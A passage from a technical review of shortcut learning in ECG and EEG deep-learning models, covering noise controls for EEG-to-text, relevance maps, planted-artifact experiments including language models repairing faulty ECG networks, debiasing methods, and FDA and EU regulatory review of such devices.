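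| Trained on | Tested on | Score with correct earlier words supplied | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The third column uses teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. Given "The US president", a language model can guess much of what follows without any EEG. Earlier studies reported scores obtained this way, although in real use the correct words are unknown. Without teacher forcing, the scores fell by about two thirds, and the output often had nothing to do with the text. For example, the model trained and tested on EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for a sentence from a film review.

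Training on EEG and testing on noise shows whether the model uses the signal, while training and testing on noise shows what score it can reach without a signal. BART's scores in both tests were similar to its score with real EEG. Without teacher forcing, a second language model, T5, lost a little over one point when Jo and colleagues switched it from EEG to noise, so it may have used something in the recordings. But a version trained only on noise scored within about a point of the EEG version, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

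The criticism influenced two 2025 surveys. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* names five further papers that may have the same problem. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* recommends that researchers always compare with noise of the same dimensions, test without teacher forcing, and report confidence intervals.

Two groups have since tried to show that EEG-to-text can work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, found that the older design produced the same sentence for every input when run without teacher forcing. It still had the highest BLEU-1 score of three models when they scored the output against the original sentences only, because common words match by chance. They therefore also tested whether the output was closer in meaning to the correct sentence than to 23 others. The older design scored 4.2%, the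 same as guessing. A newer model, GLIM, scored 10.7%, and their own model, SemKey, scored 16.2%.

Given noise instead of EEG, GLIM still wrote fluent sentences, while SemKey produced gibberish. This shows that SemKey depends on the EEG, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but its output may not depend on the sentence's meaning. The film reviews and the Wikipedia text came from separate reading tasks, and SemKey first predicts which of the two kinds of text a person is reading. If it recognized the task from the recording session, as networks did in the block-design picture experiment, it could rule out many of the 23 wrong sentences. Noise would remove that cue too, so a stricter control would use real EEG from the same person in the same task, but for a different sentence.

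Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test with eight models on the same reading data and found that results with EEG were not statistically distinguishable from results with noise. They attributed this to the data, in which nobody reads a sentence more than once, and recorded two volunteers silently recalling the same sentences on several days. On the new recordings, the best model's output correlated at 0.17 with a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning, compared with 0.07 for noise.

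One problem with that comparison is that all eight models have identical published noise results on the old and new data, to two decimal places, although one collection is in Chinese and the other in English. The noise control may not have been run separately on the new recordings. The test sentences also appeared in training, so the result applies to recognition of familiar sentences. Zhang and colleagues found that the recording day affected the EEG far more than the sentence did. On one similarity measure, two recordings of the same sentence from different days scored 18.3%, while two recordings of different sentences made close together in time scored 21.5%.

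Models that answer written questions about ECGs can ignore the signal in the same way. *Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (2025) found that adding slight noise and drift to ECGs hardly changed the scores, and took this as a sign that the language model made little use of the signal. This test can't distinguish a model that ignores the ECG from a robust one, because a good cardiologist wouldn't change a diagnosis over slight noise either.

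Replacing the whole signal is more informative. *ECG-LLM* (2026) reports that its model responded with a request for the ECG when none was provided and gave incoherent answers to noise, but it gives only examples, without error rates. *ELF* (2026) replaced the ECG with noise, with zeros, or with nothing, and all three lowered the scores. The paper rightly says that this doesn't establish that the model understands ECGs. Random numbers look nothing like a heartbeat, so a model may fail on them because they are unfamiliar. Giving the model a different patient's ECG with the same question would avoid that problem. If that ECG came from the same machine, the test would also show whether the answer depends on the heart's activity or the recording conditions.

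## Finding and removing a shortcut in a trained model

To test whether a model relies on a cue, a developer first needs a candidate, such as a device, a filter or an electrode reference, but often nobody has one. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues, for instance, never found out how their network could tell their cohorts apart. Developers without a candidate can look for the cue by mapping which parts of a recording influence the model's score, or by sorting its decisions into groups. In November 2026, researchers also tried using language models to find it.

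### What relevance maps show and miss

A relevance map gives each point in a recording a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's score. In a saliency map, the simplest kind, the number is how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in the voltage at that point. The integrated gradients method compares the recording with a baseline, such as a flat line. It fades the recording in from the baseline in small steps, measures the response at each step, and multiplies the average response by the total change in voltage:

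relevance of point *i* = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the steps

Here xᵢ is the recording's voltage at that point, bᵢ is the baseline's, and f is the model's score. The relevances add up to the difference between the recording's score and the baseline's. Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up the score, but it works backwards from the output, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it.

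Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, applied both methods to a network that another group had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. They used 600 recordings from Chinese hospitals, divided equally among atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block and normal ECGs. On average, relevance was highest around the QRS complexes. Visible P waves correctly counted against atrial fibrillation, since P waves disappear in that condition. Results on PTB-XL were similar, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned features like those in cardiology textbooks.

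In individual recordings with baseline drift or noise, relevance usually concentrated on the disturbance. The network missed one patient with atrial fibrillation, giving a score of 0.008, and the relevance in that recording clustered around an artifact in one lead. It classified another patient correctly, with a score of 0.904, although the relevance again lay mostly on an artifact. These cases show that noise can affect the network's output, but they aren't evidence of a shortcut, because nothing suggests that noise was associated with a particular diagnosis in the training data.

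The choice of method also changes the map. When the researchers made five maps of the same lead in the same recording, some highlighted the QRS peaks, while another emphasized artifacts and the stretches between peaks. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) tested which methods to trust by training networks to measure the height of one wave, such as the P wave. The map should then highlight that wave. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM (the most popular method for ECGs) tended to put the most relevance on the QRS complex whichever wave the network was measuring. Only the simple saliency map passed in all six experiments.

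A network may use the QRS complex to locate other parts of the heartbeat, so some relevance there is legitimate. But a map that highlights the QRS complex is weak evidence that the diagnosis depends on it, because three of the four methods tend to highlight it anyway.

Even an accurate map can fail to reveal a shortcut that lies in a medically important part of the signal. The real-time filter in Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues' experiment shifted the ST segment, where cardiologists look for signs of a heart attack. A network that had learned to recognize this distortion would produce a map focused on the ST segment, as would a network that detected heart attacks. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) compares 13 gradient-based methods by how well their maps match the regions that clinical guidelines describe for four heart conditions. This usefully measures clinical plausibility, but a network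 that relied on the filter's distortion could also do well on it.

A cue may also be spread across the whole recording. Researchers often average maps over many heartbeats to reduce noise, and Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that such averages can't reveal differences in frequency content or in the time between beats. Mains hum, for example, would not stand out at any point in the beat.

Relevance maps by frequency can help with cues of this kind. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) places a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in front of a trained network and carries the relevance back through it to those frequencies. Reliance on mains hum should then appear as a spike at 50 or 60 hertz. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) points out drawbacks in two other frequency methods. FreqRISE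 needs many samples and often produces noisy maps, and FLEXtime can't show when in the recording a frequency mattered.

Someone still has to recognize the cue on a relevance map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models that relied on planted artifacts and tested three kinds of explanation, including relevance maps. The explanations were ineffective when users didn't know which artifact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Relevance maps also raised false alarms about models that did not rely on the artifact. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view, that some explanations can reveal unknown cues, and proposes a common way to compare explanations. But the notch left by a filter is hard to see, like a blurred background,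 so a plausible ECG map shouldn't reassure a developer much.

### Testing concepts and grouping decisions

A concept test measures how a model responds to a feature that a person can describe, such as a wide QRS complex. The researcher collects recordings with and without the feature and finds the direction in the network's activations that best separates them. The researcher then checks, for each recording, whether a small move in that direction would raise the score for a diagnosis. The result is the share of recordings for which it would, so 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. Unlike a probe, this test measures the effect on the model's output as well as whether the information is present.

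Wagner and colleagues found that their networks consistently used the tested rules, including a wide QRS complex for left bundle branch block and abnormal Q waves for an earlier heart attack. The networks also responded to directions representing age over 75 and female sex. The test is useful for checking a suspected cue, but it can't find one that nobody has thought to collect examples of.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find cues that no one has named in advance. They planted a cue in PTB-XL by setting the first second of one lead to a constant high value in half of the ECGs with left ventricular hypertrophy (thickened muscle in the left ventricle). For each ECG with that diagnosis, they calculated how much each neuron in a late layer contributed to the model's score, then grouped ECGs with similar contributions.

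Looking for outliers, a common strategy that assumes a model treats recordings with a shortcut unusually, would have failed here. The altered ECGs formed a clear group, but they made up half the class and so looked like normal behavior. Another method, which summarizes each class by a few typical patterns of neuron use, revealed the cue. One pattern covered half of the test ECGs with the diagnosis, and its most important neurons responded to the altered second.

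A person still had to look at the examples and decide that the pattern was an artifact. That is easy when one second of a lead is flat, but a filter setting would be harder to spot. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had planted the artifact themselves.

### Language models that found planted cues

In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) asked language models to work out why an ECG network failed. The researchers, at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model received a faulty network and tools to run it and edit its 941,189 weights.

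The researchers had trained the networks on PTB-XL with a planted artifact in 98% of the heart-attack ECGs and 2% of the others. The artifact was mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, or a "muscle filter" that removed detail above about 20 hertz. In the data from a simulated second hospital, the artifact appeared in a random half of the ECGs, so it no longer predicted heart attacks. They kept only networks that the shortcut clearly harmed and that could not be fixed just by removing the artifact from the recordings.

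The language models were told that the network did worse at a second hospital, especially on heart attacks. The prompt didn't mention an artifact, but it included a strong hint, which was that relying on anything in the recording that doesn't come from the heart is a defect. The models received ECGs from the second hospital, diagnoses for 500 of them, and 30 runs of the network. They could also test the network on signals they made themselves. They were not allowed to retrain it by gradient descent, the usual method, so they had to calculate the new weights more directly.

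Claude and GLM identified all three artifacts, which recordings contained them and where in the network the shortcut was. Claude described the muscle filter as leaving frequencies up to 21 hertz untouched, halving them at 25 and removing everything above 29, while the true values were 20, 25 and 30. DeepSeek identified the hum and the pulse but never named a low-pass filter. The table shows how many of the network's heart-attack calls still changed with the artifact after each model's edit.

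| Planted artifact | Before editing | Claude Opus 5.5 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | 81% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Calibration pulse | 91% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Muscle filter | 75% | 2% | 3% | 14% |

Before the edits, the AUROC for heart attacks on new ECGs from the second hospital was 0.67 to 0.69. Claude's edits raised it to 0.84 to 0.86. The other two models' edits raised it to at least 0.83, except for DeepSeek's edit of the muscle-filter network, which raised it to 0.79.

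As a control, Varam and colleagues tested a network without a planted shortcut on patients with more severe conditions, which also lowered its performance. None of the three language models reported an artifact that wasn't there. Claude explained the drop correctly, and the other two were partly correct. The control matters because a tool that always attributed the drop to the recording would have been right in the other three cases. But one control run per model is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

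For each artifact, the best edit had an AUROC 0.007 to 0.029 lower than the best standard repair using the same 500 diagnoses. Some standard repairs, such as further training on ECGs with the artifact added at random, required knowing the cause. The results therefore suggest using a language model to find the cue, confirming the cue by adding and removing it, and then repairing the network by ordinary training.

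A successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is right. DeepSeek greatly reduced the effect of the muscle filter without identifying it. In a separate experiment with faulty EEG networks, Claude and DeepSeek almost fully repaired swapped outputs and mirrored electrodes when given feedback on accuracy, but no model named either fault in more than 17% of runs. No model could reliably work out what an EEG network did from its weights alone, so their success with the ECG networks probably depended on being able to run experiments.

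Real shortcuts would probably be harder to find. The odds of the planted artifact were about 2,400 times as high in heart-attack ECGs as in the others. For the two real PTB-XL devices that Mussabayeva and colleagues audited, the odds of a normal ECG differed by a factor of only about 11. The simulated hospital also supplied similar ECGs with and without the artifact, whereas a real hospital might apply the same filter to every recording. Each model had only one run per artifact, and a fourth language model graded the explanations. PTB-XL is public, so the models may have seen it in training. That can't have revealed which artifact the researchers had planted, but it could have helped the models detect what was unusual.

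### Breaking the link between cue and diagnosis

Once developers know the cue, the safest repairs leave it in the recordings and stop it from predicting the diagnosis. The best way to do this is to collect balanced data, for instance by recording patients and healthy people on every machine and in mixed order. Recognizing the machine then no longer helps the network predict the diagnosis during training. This also works for cues that nobody has identified, as long as they come from the machine. In Zech and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the network trained with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals did better on X-rays from Indiana than the one trained with very unequal rates. Balancing removes no medical information, but collecting new recordings is slow and expensive.

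With existing data, developers can match the groups or give rare combinations more weight. Suppose hospital A supplied 800 diseased and 200 healthy patients, and hospital B supplied 100 and 900. To give both hospitals the overall disease rate of 45%, each diseased patient from B would need a weight of 4.5 and each diseased patient from A about 0.56. The 2,000 weighted recordings would be only about as precise as 970 equally weighted ones.

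Matching can also remove real signal if the matched factor is part of the disease, as symptoms were in the COVID-19 cough study. Similarly, matching heart patients by ward could leave out most of the severe cases.

If the network has already learned useful features, retraining only its last layer, which combines those features into a score, may be enough to remove the shortcut. The developer freezes everything else and trains this layer on a small balanced dataset. According to Mussabayeva and colleagues, earlier research showed that ordinary networks often contain features good enough for this. In their own EEG experiment, they planted a link between reference and diagnosis. A last layer trained without that link did equally well however they paired the two. But retraining the last layer can't recover a sign of disease that the earlier layers discard, and a small dataset may contain a new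 shortcut.

Developers can also add the cue to training recordings at random. In *Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer–based ECG Foundation Model*, Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues added artificial mains hum near either 50 or 60 hertz to half of the training samples, at roughly 3% to 18% of the ECG's amplitude. They also added hum at two and three times that frequency, as in real interference. To make padding less informative, they cropped every recording at random and shifted it in time, so that zeros could appear at either end.

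Their challenge score on the hidden validation data rose from 0.395 for an early submission to 0.445 for the final one. The early version already included cropping and shifting, but the final one added several other changes along with the hum, so the gain can't be credited to the hum alone.

The added hum may have had little effect, for two reasons. First, the network received 100 samples a second, which can't represent frequencies above 50 hertz. Proper resampling would remove 60-hertz hum added beforehand, and hum added afterwards would look like a 40-hertz wave. The paper doesn't specify whether the hum was added before or after resampling. Second, if every Brazilian recording already contained 60-hertz hum, adding it to a quarter of the German ones would leave the other three quarters recognizable by its absence. Filtering out the existing hum before adding new hum at random would be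 better.

Random artifacts that are too strong can hide real signs of disease. For example, randomly applying a muscle filter teaches a network not to rely on the fine detail the filter removes, even if some of that detail would help with diagnosis.

### Removing the cue from the signal or the network

Harmonizing the signals means giving all recordings the same sampling rate, filtering, length and amplitude range. It is simple and often worthwhile, but it limits every recording to the information available in the poorest ones. A common upper limit of 45 hertz removes mains hum along with the finest detail of the QRS complex. Scaling all ECGs to the same amplitude hides differences between amplifiers, but also the tall waves that doctors use to recognize thickened heart muscle. Harmonizing may also miss unknown differences between recordings, which may be why Singstad and colleagues' Chagas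 network still scored near chance after such steps.

Another approach is to penalize reliance on the cue during further training. The network then minimizes

diagnostic error + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can measure how strongly the score responds to the affected part of the recording, or to the direction inside the network that represents the cue. A third option, which needs no training, is to erase that direction whenever the network runs.

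Pahde and colleagues tried all three on their ECG network. They added the flat second to every test ECG and counted how many ECGs without left ventricular hypertrophy the network labeled as having it. They also used relevance maps to measure how much the network relied on the flat second.

| Repair | False hypertrophy calls | Relevance on the flat second |
|---|---|---|
| Further training without a penalty | 43% | 48% |
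| Penalty on the affected second | 32% | 57% |
| Penalty on the cue's direction | 9% | 26% |
| Erasing the cue's direction | 2% | 28% |

The first penalty reduced the false calls but increased the relevance on the artifact. Someone who judged this repair by its relevance map would have thought it made the network worse. Overall accuracy was also a poor guide because it covered all 23 heart conditions in the dataset. It rose only from 94% to 96% after the most effective repairs.

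Erasing the direction worked well here, probably because a flat second looks nothing like a heartbeat. Accuracy on unaltered ECGs stayed at 96%, although a small increase in missed hypertrophy might not show in that figure. When the cue resembles a real sign of disease, erasing its direction can greatly reduce accuracy. In one image network for skin lesions, erasing the direction for a planted black circle cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 85% to 42%. Erasing it only in pictures that seemed to contain the circle kept accuracy at 84%.

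Because of the same problem, Mussabayeva and colleagues declined to repair CLEF-Small in their audit. Lin and colleagues could remove information about identity from EEG models only where each person had been recorded in both states.

### Adversarial training on the Chagas data

Adversarial training is meant to keep source information out of the network from the start. One classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from the network's internal features, while another learns to predict the source. The developer reverses the source classifier's training signal before it reaches the network, so the network learns features that make the sources harder to tell apart.

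This works best when each source contains both sick and healthy people. If all the sick people come from one source and all the healthy people from another, removing all information about the source also removes all information about the diagnosis. The training signals from the two classifiers then conflict, and the result depends largely on how strong the developer makes the reversed signal.

Dong, Bao and colleagues, in *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening*, faced this problem in the 2025 Chagas competition. They left out CODE-15% because its labels were self-reported, and trained on SaMi-Trop, whose patients all have Chagas, and PTB-XL, whose patients presumably do not. Although they had filtered all the recordings to 0.5–45 Hz and converted them to a common sampling rate and length, a simple Chagas classifier overfitted quickly in early experiments.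 They took this as a sign of hidden differences between the datasets.

To protect the signs of disease, they divided each source into normal and abnormal ECGs and trained the network to recognize all four groups.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| SaMi-Trop (Chagas) | 286 | 1,345 |
| PTB-XL (no Chagas) | 9,514 | 12,285 |

This trains the network to keep information about abnormal heartbeats, which occur in both sources. But the diagnosis still matches the source exactly among both abnormal and normal ECGs, so the network can't learn which abnormalities are typical of Chagas without also learning to separate the sources.

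On these counts, ranking every abnormal ECG above every normal one would give an AUROC of about 0.63. Dong and colleagues reached an average of 0.883 in cross-validation, so their network had learned more than whether an ECG was abnormal. The local test can't show whether the additional performance came from signs of Chagas or traces of the data source.

Their challenge score was 0.824 in cross-validation and 0.270 on the hidden data, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The training data had 1,631 positives among 23,430 recordings, and the top 5% of recordings would be about 1,170. Even a perfect ranking could place only 72% of the positives in that top 5%, so the 0.824 must refer to a different mix of recordings. In the hidden cohorts, where about 2% of people had Chagas, a perfect model could score 1.0.

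The researchers blamed the drop partly on the remaining link between diagnosis and source. They also had few Chagas patients with normal ECGs, which made it hard to separate signs of Chagas from abnormalities in general.

The hidden score is still fairly good for a model trained on these two collections. Singstad and colleagues and Ikurumi both scored close to chance with the same pair. Adversarial training may have helped, but Dong and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on more than 170,000 ECGs, and they didn't report a hidden score without adversarial training.

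Using CODE-15% in place of PTB-XL might have helped more than any change to the training method. Singstad and colleagues' score rose sharply when they made this switch, even though CODE-15%'s labels are less reliable.

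## What regulatory review asks for and what it can see

A company usually has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell ECG or EEG software as a medical device in the United States. In the European Union, most such products need a certificate from an independent organization before they can carry the CE mark. Reviewers can ask for data that never become public, but a hospital that wants to know whether a product depends on a particular ECG machine has to start from the short summary that the FDA publishes for each cleared device.

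### How software reaches the US market

Most of this software goes through the 510(k) route. The company compares its product with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, and argues that the two are substantially equivalent. They must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can file a De Novo request. The FDA then creates a new device category with its own requirements, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Products sold purely for wellness, now including some that estimate blood pressure at the wrist, can avoid all these routes.

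Anumana's algorithm for detecting a low ejection fraction, which Carter and colleagues tested at four health systems, went through 510(k) review. The FDA (2023) received the application on 5 September and cleared it on 28 September. The predicate was Viz HCM, a De Novo product that checks the ECG for signs of abnormally thick heart muscle. Substantial equivalence therefore didn't require the two products to detect the same disease, and the evidence of accuracy came from Anumana's own study.

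### Reading the Anumana summary

Companies write these summaries themselves. Much of Anumana's nine-page summary is a table comparing its algorithm with Viz HCM. One row describes Viz HCM as software for 12-lead ECGs, while another lists its inputs as blood pressure, oximetry and other readings from a bedside monitoring platform. The second description probably came from a different application, so a reader can't assume that someone checked every line.

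Anumana developed the algorithm on data from 93,722 Mayo Clinic patients and set aside 30% of them for an internal test, in which sensitivity was 85.7% and specificity 84.2%. In the four-system study, sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity 83.6%. A drop of about one point is good evidence against a shortcut that works only at Mayo Clinic, though a cue that all these hospitals share could still have raised both results.

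On most other points, a reader needs the paper by Carter and colleagues as well.

| Question | Clearance summary | Carter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test hospitals supply training data? | Training data from Mayo Clinic, test sites unnamed | The researchers chose sites outside Mayo Clinic |
| Did results differ between sites? | "Not statistically significant" | Sensitivity and specificity above 80% at every site |
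| Did results differ between ECG machines? | "Not statistically significant" | No difference found, but three sites used General Electric machines and one used Philips |
| Why did the software reject 2,040 ECGs? | They failed its quality checks | 1,719 came from machines with an incompatible filter setting |
| What if each rejected ECG counts as an error? | Not reported | Sensitivity 76.5%, specificity 72.7% |

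The phrase "not statistically significant" gives less reassurance than it seems to. Anumana compared the sites by their diagnostic odds ratio:

sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) × specificity / (1 − specificity)

The ratio for the whole study is about 28. A hospital with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75% would have a ratio of 27, as would one with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. The test would find no difference between them, although the second hospital would miss 25% of its patients with a low ejection fraction and the first would miss 10%. The paper rules out such a difference in sensitivity among the four sites, but the summary alone doesn't. A test can also miss a real difference when a group is small, and the summary doesn't give the number of ECGs from each of the four machine models.

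For a buyer, the most important omission may be the explanation of the rejected ECGs. According to the summary, the algorithm works with "compatible" machines that provide 500 samples a second. A hospital's machines could provide that sampling rate and still use the incompatible filter setting.

Anumana later asked to add two more Philips machines, the PageWriter TC50 and TC30, and the FDA (2025) cleared this version in July 2025. The summary lists only software and labeling verification as performance evidence, with no results on patients' ECGs from the new machines. The original study included the TC70 from the same series, so the three may process signals in the same way, in which case another patient study would add little. But the summary doesn't compare their signals, and recording the same patients on an old and a new model would have been an inexpensive way to check.

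### An EEG seizure detector tested on one recording system

Ceribell makes a portable EEG system for hospitals and software that marks possible seizures in the recordings. The FDA cleared a new version of the software in April 2025 (FDA, 2025). Ceribell tested it on 1,701 patients, about half of them under 18, and excluded nobody. Three neurologists who couldn't see the software's output reviewed the recordings, and a seizure counted if two of them agreed. The software detected 93.9% of the 346 episodes in which seizures took up at least a tenth of the time (95% confidence interval 90.0% to 96.5%). It raised 0.18 false alarms an hour, or about one every six hours. The false alarm rate was twice as high in children under 12 as in adults.

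This summary is more explicit about independence than Anumana's. It states that Ceribell used none of the validation data to train the algorithm. Other recordings from the same hospitals could still have been in the training data, so the test might be internal or external validation in the sense used here.

Every test recording came from Ceribell's own EEG device. If hospitals use the software only with that device, differences between manufacturers won't affect its performance, but differences between hospitals still could. Ceribell analyzed the results by site and reported "acceptable variation among subgroups", but the summary doesn't give the number of hospitals, the results for each, or a definition of "acceptable".

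The results by age group show why the numbers behind such a verdict matter. Among patients aged 12 to 17, the software detected all ten episodes of almost continuous seizure activity. The summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100%, which can't be right for ten cases. Ceribell explained the problem in its summary for a related product, which the FDA (2023) cleared two years earlier. Its usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the observed cases, so if all of them are successes, every resample is perfect. Ceribell therefore added a Wilson interval, which runs from 72% to 100% for ten successes out of ten. The same method would also give the teenagers a lower bound of 72%, barely above the 70% that the software had to exceed.

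Companies can publish results by site. The summary for Ceribell software that the FDA cleared in June 2026 reports them for one component, which removes artifacts such as eye blinks from the EEG (FDA, 2026). Ceribell compared this component with an existing product, Persyst, by how much each improved the signal-to-noise ratio.

| Hospital | Ceribell's advantage (decibels) | 95% confidence interval |
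|---|---|---|
| Temple University | 2.01 | 0.75 to 3.26 |
| Stanford | 1.25 | 0.30 to 2.20 |
| Massachusetts General | 0.05 | −1.00 to 1.10 |
| All three | 1.12 | 0.51 to 1.74 |

The component passed because it only had to be no worse than Persyst. But the table shows that its advantage disappeared at Massachusetts General. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the hospitals close to the usual 5% threshold for significance, so a summary that gave only the test result might well have called it "not statistically significant". The groups are small, with 12 to 14 cases per hospital and 40 in total, although the summary describes a dataset of 120 recordings and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

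### Arrhythmia software and its reference recordings

Software that detects heartbeats and abnormal rhythms has an older kind of test. The US standard ANSI/AAMI EC57 describes how to run such software on shared databases in which experts have labeled every beat. The tester matches each beat the software finds with a labeled beat at nearly the same time. The main results are sensitivity, the share of labeled beats the software found, and positive predictivity, the share of its detections that were real beats. Companies' results are comparable because they all use the same recordings and counting rules.

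The best-known of these databases, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, contains 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, made in Boston between 1975 and 1979. Its count of about 110,000 labeled beats overstates its size, because beats from one person resemble each other, as segments of one person's EEG do. The recordings also come from a single laboratory, so a good result can't show whether the software works with other recorders.

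The bigger weakness is that anyone can download the recordings and their labels. A company can train on them, or keep adjusting its software until it passes. Either would be leakage, and readers could not detect it from the score. A company can keep the database out of development, but readers can only assume it did so unless the summary says so. Private test recordings, like those in the Chagas competition, avoid this problem, but somebody has to pay to collect them and replace them once companies have learned too much from repeated attempts.

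EC57 doesn't cover detecting low ejection fraction or seizures, so Anumana and Ceribell had to assemble their own test sets, which were much larger and more recent than the standard ones.

### How much companies disclose

In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) read the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 93 devices didn't report an evaluation at more than one site. The summaries for 126 reported only retrospective studies, in which the company ran the software on existing recordings.

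Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined a larger set of 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The summaries for 505 of them reported a clinical performance study, and 41 of those studies were prospective. The two counts used different categories, so they don't show whether disclosure improved. Most of the devices in both counts were for medical imaging, so the percentages are a poor guide to ECG and EEG software.

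Both counts measure what companies disclosed, and reviewers may have seen more. The Anumana summary would count as reporting a multi-site evaluation, even though it gives no result for any single site. A retrospective design is also a smaller problem for some questions than for others. Stored ECGs work well for testing whether an algorithm transfers between machines, but they can't show how doctors respond to its alerts.

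### Guidance that is still a draft

The FDA has proposed asking for more detail in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it released on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). According to *AI as health care*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft encourages developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early, and monitor devices after sale for problems such as drift. The draft also recommends that companies explain where their data came from and how they kept test data separate from training data. These last two requests are the most useful for shortcut learning, because a reviewer who knows which hospital and machine supplied each group of patients can do the simple counts that exposed the problem in the Chagas data.

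The FDA has not finalized the draft. It received 48 comments, and some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover every kind of AI or only the more advanced ones, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. For the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, the documents it publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Companies could still depart from the final version's recommendations if they had another way to meet the law's requirements.

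### Updating a model after clearance

Retraining the model in a cleared device changes the device, and a significant change normally requires a new application. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan with the original application, the company can later make those changes without a new application. The FDA finished its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains which changes still require a new application.

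Anumana's and Ceribell's products have such plans. According to Anumana's 2025 summary, the company will test each update on recordings from several centers and add at least 20% new data each time. Sensitivity and specificity must be at least as high as before, and one of them must improve, either in the estimate or in the lower end of its confidence interval.

That last condition may be easy to meet. Suppose an update has the same 84.5% sensitivity as the current version, but the test set includes a fifth more patients with a low ejection fraction, 1,315 instead of 1,096. The larger set alone raises the lower end of the interval from 82.2% to about 82.4%. Whether this would count as an improvement depends on whether Anumana also reruns the old version on the larger set, which the summary doesn't specify. Most of the test data can also stay the same between updates. If the company tries several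 candidates on it and releases the best, the reported result will be somewhat too high.

Ceribell's plan requires an independent test set and "previously established acceptance criteria". If these are the criteria used for clearance, an update that detected only 80% of the frequent seizures would pass, although the current version detects 94%. Ceribell would have little reason to release such an update, but the plan as summarized wouldn't prevent it.

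Neither summary sets a minimum result for each hospital or machine. A retrained ECG model could therefore improve its pooled result but do worse at a new hospital, as one of Zech and colleagues' X-ray networks did. Separate minimums for each hospital and machine would make this harder to miss, if each group had enough patients.

### The European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer assembles the evidence, and a notified body, an independent organization designated by a national authority, reviews it. Only the lowest-risk devices are exempt from this review, and most diagnostic software is in a higher class. Once the device passes, the manufacturer adds the CE mark and can sell it throughout the EU.

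Outsiders usually see less of this evidence in Europe than in the United States. The EU regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. An ECG algorithm below that class can therefore be sold in Europe without a public document like Anumana's.

The AI Act adds a second set of duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if it needs review by a notified body, as most do. Its maker will have to meet requirements on data governance, accuracy, robustness, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The data rule is the most relevant to shortcut learning, because it requires datasets to reflect the setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. An ECG company could reasonably read "setting" to include hospitals and recording machines.

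These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament and the Council signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them, partly because of a shortage of technical standards. For AI in medical devices, they will now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. That standard covers quality management, so manufacturers still have no official standard that defines adequate test data.

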